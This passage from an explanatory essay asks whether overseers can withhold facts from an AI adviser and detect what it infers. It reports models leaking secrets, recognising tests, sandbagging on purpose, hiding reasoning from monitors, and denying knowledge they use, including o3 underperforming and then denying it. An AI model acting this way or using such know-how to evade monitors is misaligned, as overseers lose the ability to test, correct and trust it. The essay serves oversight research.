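The same thing can happen in the budget example. Suppose the project manager sends the department a warning letter whenever the figure is in the upper half of its fifth, and the overseer removes that letter from the file. If the letters are numbered, the adviser can see that one is missing, and it learns the same bit the warning would have given it. As calculated earlier, that bit raises the overseer's loss from 0.0033 to 0.0113.

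The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, showed that this reasoning can reveal everything someone chooses not to disclose. Imagine sellers whose products have a grade from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. A seller can prove the grade or keep silent, but cannot lie about it, and buyers pay the average grade they expect. If every seller kept silent, buyers would pay 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by proving it. Buyers can predict this, so they assume that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, and they pay 2. Sellers with a 3 then prove their grade, which lowers the price of a silent seller's product to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 prove theirs too. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so buyers know that a silent seller has a 1. Economists call this *unraveling*.

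The inference from silence depends on buyers knowing that the seller could have proved the grade. If half of all sellers had never had their product graded, a silent seller might have no grade to show. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 could then stay silent too, and buyers would pay any silent seller about 2.57. Likewise, a gap in a file reveals less if files often have gaps for ordinary reasons.

The remedy is to withhold by a rule that does not depend on the hidden fact. If the clerk blacks out the audit line in every file, whatever the auditors found, the bar can't change anyone's beliefs about their findings. Government agencies follow this principle when they refuse to confirm or deny something. The CIA did so in the 1970s when a journalist requested records about the Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Such an answer protects a secret only if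 the agency also gives it when there is nothing to hide. If the agency said "we have no such records" whenever that was true, every refusal would confirm that records existed.

A fixed redaction rule hides harmless facts along with harmful ones, which makes exceptions tempting. But if an overseer releases good audit results because they are harmless, the AI can infer that a redacted result is bad. It is safer to set the rule before anyone has seen the fact and have a simple program apply it. The program should also make every redaction bar the same size, since a bar's width is a clue to the words beneath it.

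Many redaction methods break this rule because a person or a model reads the text to decide what to remove. In entity neutering, for example, the number of masking rounds is itself a clue, because a text that has been through many rounds probably concerns an easily recognised company.

### The missing fission papers

Alchian identified a secret material from public share prices, but a gap in what is published can also reveal a secret. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. In early 1942 he looked through foreign journals for responses and found none. He also noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. He concluded that they were secretly trying to build a weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

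American physicists had agreed to hold back papers on fission. Their silence was informative only to someone who knew who had been publishing on the subject and how often. It also revealed much less than the papers would have, since Flyorov could infer from it that a programme existed but not how to build a bomb. The Soviet government also had reports from its spies, so his letter was not its only reason to act.

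A fixed rule could hardly have prevented this, because the physicists would have had to withhold fission papers from the start, before anyone had a reason to. An overseer who starts hiding a subject partway through a long correspondence has the same problem. A language model may be good at noticing the change, since its developers trained it to predict what comes next in a text.

### What a question gives away

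Suppose 30% of projects are over budget, and the overseer asks for a legal review of the supplier contracts in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. An AI that receives such a request can raise its estimated probability that the project is over budget from 30% to 63% before it reads any contracts.

A question can convey only what the person asking knows or suspects. An overseer who has no idea of the exact budget figure cannot give it away by asking about the project, but staff who know it might if they draft her questions. She can reduce the risk by asking the same questions about every project, though some of the answers will then be ones she doesn't need. A fixed list also rules out follow-up questions, which are often the most useful ones.

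### Secrets that show in a model's writing

A language model might prepare the adviser's inputs, for example by summarising records that contain the withheld figure. The overseer would tell this model to leave the figure out. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested how well models keep a secret. They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to say which one had a given word as its secret. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

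None of the stories contained the secret word, but many were about something related to it. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. In another version of the test, the researchers told the models to avoid every theme, image or word that a reader could associate with the secret.

| Model | Right story chosen when told not to reveal the word | Right story chosen when told to avoid all associations |
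|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Secrets can leak even when the scores in the last column are low. With Claude Opus 4.6, the guesser picked the wrong story 75% of the time, so anyone who knew that the writer was avoiding its secret could reverse the guess and be right 75% of the time. The writers strayed conspicuously far from their secrets. To avoid "patience", the same model wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over 90 miles an hour. Only DeepSeek's stories scored close to chance.

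When told to avoid all associations with the secret, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret was. But when the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader who had seen several of its stories could have picked out that one because the lighthouse was missing.

Naming the secret outright was harder. Given up to 20 guesses and no list of candidates, the models named the exact word in 45 of 210 trials when the writer was told not to reveal it, and in 2 of 210 when the writer was avoiding all associations with it. The matching test is more relevant to the overseer, though, because her adviser can profit from narrowing the figure down without knowing it exactly.

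More capable models leaked more. In the Llama family, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. Better readers also detected more leakage: Claude Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself. Telling the writer to concentrate on a decoy word helped most models hide the secret. For Llama 4, detection of the real secret fell to chance level, but the decoy leaked instead.

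Very short texts leaked nothing about which word was the secret. When asked for a short joke, Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. For the other four, it told a joke about a library, which it also told every time it had no secret. A text satisfies the fixed rule if it stays the same whatever the secret is. But the atoms joke never appeared without a secret, so an attentive reader would have known from it that the model had one.

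These secrets were single words in very short prompts, with little else to influence the story. Holtzman and West expect that a longer prompt might mask the secret and that more constrained writing may leak less. When the models wrote five-paragraph essays on a topic of their choice, only Llama 4's essays leaked the secret clearly above chance. A dry project summary might therefore leak less than a story. Still, an overseer has little reason to let a model that knows the exact figure write freely for her adviser. She could have it choose one of five fixed sentences, which would keep the capacity factor at 5, or remove the figure before the model reads the records.

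### Recognising a test

Developers test AI systems before release and usually want a system to behave as it would in real use, so they want to hide from it that it is taking a test. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*. It has been measured more closely than any other inference that overseers want to prevent.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real conversations from 61 sources and tested whether nine leading models could tell them apart. On the scale used for the X-ray models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92 in a simple comparison. The best model score rose to 0.95 on transcripts of an AI agent using software tools to carry out a task. The models were also far better than chance at identifying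 what a test was for.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Comparing these scores with those from the 2025 experiment does not show how much models have improved, because the transcripts and questions differ. The researchers found that these choices affect scores a lot. Using the same questions for every model could lower a score by up to 0.08, and real conversations written by Claude models looked more real to every judge. The method also asks the model directly whether it is looking at a test, so it shows what the model can recognise when prompted but not whether it would consider the question unprompted.

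Developers can compare tests with their own customers' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison at OpenAI with GPT-5.2. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares the behavior of six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. The detailed figures from that study are in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

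| What the researchers measured | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 labels a transcript as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| GPT-5.2 writes in its reasoning that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Six models write in their reasoning that they are being tested | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |

The real-use rates in the last row are much higher than GPT-5.2's, probably because the researchers chose moments that resembled the safety test. These rates show that models also suspect they are being tested when they are not.

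How much a model should conclude from such a suspicion depends on its prior probability of being tested. GPT-5.2 was about 18 times as likely to label a transcript as a test when it came from a test as when it came from real use. At those rates, the suspicion would be right about 95% of the time if half of all conversations were tests, but only about 2% of the time if one in a thousand were.

Anthropic's *system cards*, the documents that describe a model's tests at release, include several measures of whether a model can tell it is being tested. One is the rate of automated audit transcripts in which the model's internal activity suggests both that it took the situation for a test and that this affected a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a rate of 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5,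 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Counting only the times a model says it is being tested can mislead, because it may notice a test without saying so. The card for Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but that further analysis suggested it could often tell anyway. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found this ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

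### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's recognition of a test matters to an evaluator mainly if it changes the model's behaviour. The size of this effect is disputed. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes "only modest behavioral effects". Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier and smaller model, because the model had recognised the scenarios so often. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card contains almost nothing on whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

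Hsu and Arnesen found that all six of their models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. The test measured whether a model respects warnings it comes across while working. Models that correctly guessed this purpose succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially. So a model's behaviour depended on what it inferred the evaluator was looking for.

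A small experiment with a newer model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative. It also doesn't clearly contradict Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line both announced the test and hinted at its purpose.

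### Making tests realistic

GPT-5.2 recognised tests largely from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". An evaluator can remove such features one at a time, but others may remain. Williams and colleagues instead take real conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The model then gets the same kind of input in a test as in real use, which is also the principle behind blacking out every audit line. On three measures of evaluation awareness, rates in the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

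Replaying is harder when the model uses tools, because the evaluator has to invent what each tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. A third model then compared real and simulated endings to the same session, and at first it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

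Others have improved tests that an auditing model writes from scratch. *Petri* is a widely used tool for this. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method for making such tests more realistic. The tested models judged its transcripts more realistic than Petri's in 62% to 82% of comparisons. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead continues real working sessions. To check realism, it compares the results with 30 real sessions. These deliberately include 10 in which the AI had misbehaved, so that the judge couldn't recognise a test simply because something went wrong in it.

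OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test setting that looked realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Replaying conversations can also miss rare failures, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a sample of one million.

Some tests may be impossible to disguise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the institute's own programming sessions as its standard of realism, and notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to an AI. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however convincing the details. If developers later give such work to models, a model would probably have the same suspicion in real use, and the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

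## Whether the overseer can find out what the AI has inferred

The argument's fourth premise is that the overseer cannot tell whether her AI adviser has worked out the withheld fact. She can question the AI, test it, train it further, read its reasoning, examine its internal activity or compare its reports with the truth. Most of these checks can prove that the AI knows something but not that it doesn't.

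### Asking the AI

Asking the AI directly is the weakest check, because a biased adviser gains by seeming ignorant. A language model can also deny knowledge that it is using. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a model on 500 questions about matters such as health and lifestyle, with answers that all suited a woman, and a second version on answers that suited a man. The examples never stated the user's gender, so each model had to infer it. The researchers also trained the models to deny knowing the gender. The models then gave advice that fitted it while denying that they had any information about it.

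The researchers easily got around this denial by writing the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. A smaller model given these continuations named the right gender more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Making the AI complete a sentence is less useful when the overseer doesn't know what it has inferred. If she makes it continue the words "The exact figure is", it will produce a number whether or not it has inferred the figure. She can tell a good estimate from an invented one only by comparing it with the true figure.

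### Testing the AI

Suppose the overseer gives the AI the files of ten finished projects whose exact figures she knows. For each project, she tells it which fifth of the range contains the figure and asks whether the figure is in the upper or lower half of that fifth. An AI that was guessing would get all ten right only about once in a thousand tries, so a perfect score would be strong evidence that the AI knew more than she had told it.

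A poor score is much weaker evidence of ignorance. The overseer may have asked in the wrong way, as with the GPT-3.5 models that revealed which coin they had seen only through their probabilities. The AI may also refuse to answer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 63.3% on one set of laboratory questions, or 90.0% if refusals counted as correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes capability tests as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since better prompts or further training might bring out more.

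A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both. Another model monitored their written reasoning for signs of this. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In a programming test, it caught none of Astra's. One of the monitors that OpenAI uses in practice sees the answers as well as the reasoning, but it caught almost none of the deliberate errors in the multiple-choice test, even when OpenAI had not told the models to hide them. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret.

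These results show what Astra can do when told to, but not how often it would do so unprompted. When OpenAI told it to underperform and mentioned only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it did not hide what it was doing. There is some evidence that models underperform for their own reasons. According to Cywiński and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues documented a case in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and then denied it.

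An overseer can detect clumsy sandbagging. An AI that got 80% of the questions about upper and lower halves wrong would clearly know something about the answers. But it could hide this knowledge completely by answering at random, which takes no skill. The overseer would therefore expect a score of 50% both from an ignorant AI and from one that was concealing everything it knew.

### Training the AI further

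If a small amount of extra training makes an AI good at something, the AI probably had the ability already. The evidence is clearest when the training text is unrelated to the ability, because such text can't supply missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained their circuit-broken models on unrelated text and showed that the models had kept the forbidden knowledge.

The result is harder to interpret if the extra training concerns the hidden subject. Suppose the overseer trains a copy of her adviser on 20 past projects with their correct figures and then tests it on other projects. If its estimates become accurate, it could probably have made accurate estimates before the training, because 20 examples are too few to teach it what projects cost. If it needs 5,000 examples, the training itself may have taught it what they cost. The boundary between these cases is unclear, and the experiments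 with filtered models differed widely on how much text it takes to restore missing knowledge.

This method also tests only whether the AI *can* infer the figure, not whether it did when writing a particular report. Still, if the test shows that it can, the overseer has enough reason to stop relying on the AI's ignorance.

### Reading its written reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer. If the adviser writes that twelve engineers for nine months would put the figure at about 0.57, the overseer knows it has made the inference. But if its written reasoning doesn't mention the figure, the adviser may still have worked it out.

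Questions that combine several facts can measure how much a model can work out without writing down any steps. For example, to say which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. In tests from January 2026, models had to answer such questions immediately, with no written steps.

| Model | Two-step questions answered correctly | Three-step questions answered correctly |
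|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got these scores when the prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, which let them do more computation before answering. Without the count, Gemini's scores were 46% and 18%. Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini's reasoning completely, so there is a small chance that the model sometimes used hidden reasoning and its scores are too high.

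Estimating a budget is more like adding up several quantities than following a chain of facts, and models are better at adding. When Gemini had to recall six numbers, such as the ages at which composers died, and add them up, its answer was within 10 of the correct total (typically around 288) 75% of the time. A biased adviser can benefit from even this rough an estimate.

A controlled study found a sharp limit on how well older models reason without writing out the steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Two such facts were that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the separate facts, and when they wrote out the steps, they could usually name the city where Russ's spouse was born. When they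 had to answer without the steps, they did no better than chance. The researchers tried to make the first fact available earlier in the model's processing than the second, but this did not help.

The limit did not apply when the model already knew one of the facts. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned who created Scala in pretraining. It answered questions of this kind correctly about 20% of the time without writing out any reasoning. It could also combine two invented facts if they had appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt.

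The January tests fit this pattern, since they used facts that models already knew from pretraining. An adviser's inferences would usually fit it too, because the staffing plan is in its prompt and it already knows what engineers earn. A model may find it harder to combine two documents it saw separately in later training. But Balesni and colleagues warn that failures to combine them may come from the artificial way researchers teach the facts.

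Newer models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute had Astra and Sol solve competition maths problems with no written steps. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that take people about 30.9 minutes, while Sol did so on problems that take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, but results on a small set of newly invented questions make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one the airport in the last capital city down the Danube is named after. Astra answered correctly in 70% of 50 attempts and Sol in none.

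Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models questions and rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

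There are still limits to what Astra can hide. OpenAI gave it difficult maths problems to solve secretly while it worked on a programming task. Astra could not normally solve these problems without writing out its working. It solved some of them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. An overseer who reads everything could expect to notice a long and difficult inference, but might miss a short one, such as estimating a cost from a staffing plan, which may take only two or three steps.

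An overseer could also ask how much unwritten reasoning a system's design allows. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a measure based on the longest series of calculations a model can perform without an intermediate step in readable text. If developers published this number, the overseer could prefer a system that has to write down more of its reasoning, but she could not tell from the number what a particular system had inferred.

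OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

### Looking inside the model

If an AI uses an inference without writing it down, its internal activity must still carry that inference in some form. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried to read such inferences from the internal activity of models that play Taboo, a game where one player describes a secret word without saying it. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, each to give hints about a different secret word. The word never appeared in that copy's training conversations, where the players always guessed wrong, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

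The researchers read the models' activity in two ways. A language model processes text in a series of layers and converts the activity of the last layer into a probability for each possible next token. The first method, the *logit lens*, applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. When the secret was "smile", the lens showed a high probability for that word in some of the later layers while the model wrote hints, although the model never wrote the word. The second method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that splits the activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. The researchers took the most active features as guesses at the secret.

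The table gives the share of models whose word each method found in at least one of ten attempts.

| Method | One guess per attempt | Five guesses per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the word | 0% | |
| Use prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | |
| Write the start of the answer, before any hints | 15% | |
| Write the start of the answer, after three rounds of hints | 70% | |
| Have another model guess from the hints | 95% | |
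| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 35% | 55% |

The internal methods found words that the models would not reveal when asked, but the best method was to guess the words from the models' hints, without examining their internals. The researchers doubt that this would work on a model that was actually hiding something, since such a model would not be trying to give useful hints.

Cywiński and colleagues later extended the comparison to the gender models and to a model that followed a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing the instruction. Information from inside the models usually helped the smaller model guess the secret, but writing the start of the secret-keeping model's answer for it worked better. Almost nothing worked when they asked new Taboo models direct questions. A model can refuse such a question without using its secret, and the internal methods can detect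 only what the model is using at the time. An overseer should therefore examine her adviser's internal activity while it is writing its report rather than while it is answering questions about what it knows.

Finding a planted secret does not show that these methods would find an unknown inference. The researchers knew what kind of secret to look for, and they chose which layer to read because the secret words often appeared there. They also told the smaller model that made the guesses whether to look for a word, an instruction or a gender. The overseer would also know roughly what to look for, since she knows which fact she withheld. But a budget estimate may not appear as a single word, and an AI reading a file full of costs will have many other numbers in its activity.

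A planted secret may also be unusually easy to read. Narrow training on one subject can leave traces of that subject throughout a model's activity, even when the subject is irrelevant. In an early draft of their later study, the researchers found that this had made the internal methods unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. They then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. The training data for the 20 models in the first study contained only Taboo conversations, so the success rates on those models may be too high for the same reason. Training would not leave such traces of an inference that an AI makes while reading a file.

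The overseer could instead use past projects to train a simple program that predicts the exact figure from the AI's internal activity. If the program failed, a better one might still succeed. If it succeeded, the program might have made the inference itself, because the AI's activity contains the staffing plan the AI has just read. A program trained on enough projects could learn to estimate costs from that plan, even if the AI never did.

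### Comparing reports with the truth

The overseer's losses come from what the adviser reports, so she can test the reports directly. She takes cases where she knows the withheld fact and checks whether the reports vary with it when they should not. Such comparisons can expose knowledge that a model denies having. Cywiński and colleagues asked their gender models questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender, and the models did much better than chance.

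OpenAI uses a similar method when it changes one detail of a task and compares Astra's answers with and without the change. In two sets of tests, the change altered how often Astra gave certain answers, but in its written reasoning Astra gave a different justification that appeared independent of the change. Comparing many answers revealed this influence, which someone reading a single answer would probably have missed.

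In the budget example, an adviser that always works out the exact figure exaggerates in 40% of projects, all of which have figures in the upper half of a fifth. An adviser that knows only which fifth the figure is in never exaggerates. Another adviser might work out the exact figure in only some projects. For that case, the table shows how many past projects the overseer has to test for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exaggerated report. She needs to test fewer if she picks only projects in which an informed adviser would exaggerate.

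| Share of projects in which the adviser works out the figure | Projects chosen at random | Projects chosen because exaggeration would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 45.1% | 16 | 5 |
| 10% | 74 | 29 |
| 2.8% | 266 | 106 |
| 1% | 748 | 299 |

The rates of 45.1% and 2.8% are those at which language models matched anonymous accounts in the experiments by Lermen and colleagues.

Unlike the other checks, this one gives the overseer useful information even when it finds nothing. If she sees no exaggeration in 299 well-chosen projects, she can be 95% confident that the adviser works out the figure and exploits it in less than 1% of such projects. A rate of 1% would raise her expected loss only from 0.0033 to 0.0034. An adviser that exaggerated less often to avoid detection would also do her less harm. She can get this assurance without knowing what the adviser has inferred or how.

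The numbers are this small only because the model assumes that an honest adviser never makes a mistake. If an honest adviser names a fifth that is too high in 5% of cases, wherever the figure lies, one exaggerated report proves nothing. The overseer then has to compare how often the adviser exaggerates when the figure is in the upper half of its fifth and when it is in the lower half. If the adviser's inferences raise the upper-half rate to 15%, she needs about 140 projects from each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If they raise it only to 7%, she needs about 2,200 from each, and few organisations have that many comparable projects.

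The comparison also helps her tell hidden knowledge from a bias larger than she expected. An adviser that knew only which fifth the figure was in, but had a bias well above 0.1, would exaggerate equally often in both halves of the fifth. If the adviser exaggerates more often when the figure is in the upper half, that suggests it knows where in the fifth the figure lies.

If she has too few past projects, she can make two versions of one file that have the same signal but different staffing plans, one of them taken from a cheaper project in the same fifth. She then runs fresh copies of the AI many times on each version. If the reports differ between versions, the AI is using the staffing plan to decide which fifth to name. She doesn't need to know the project's true figure to do this, but the test covers only the clues she thinks to change.

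All these calculations assume that the AI adviser behaves the same way in the test as in real use. If it recognised the old projects as a test, it could report honestly on them and exaggerate later. The overseer can avoid this problem by dropping the separate test and checking real reports after the projects have finished. But a project that receives too much money may spend all of it, and its accounts would then seem to confirm the exaggerated report.
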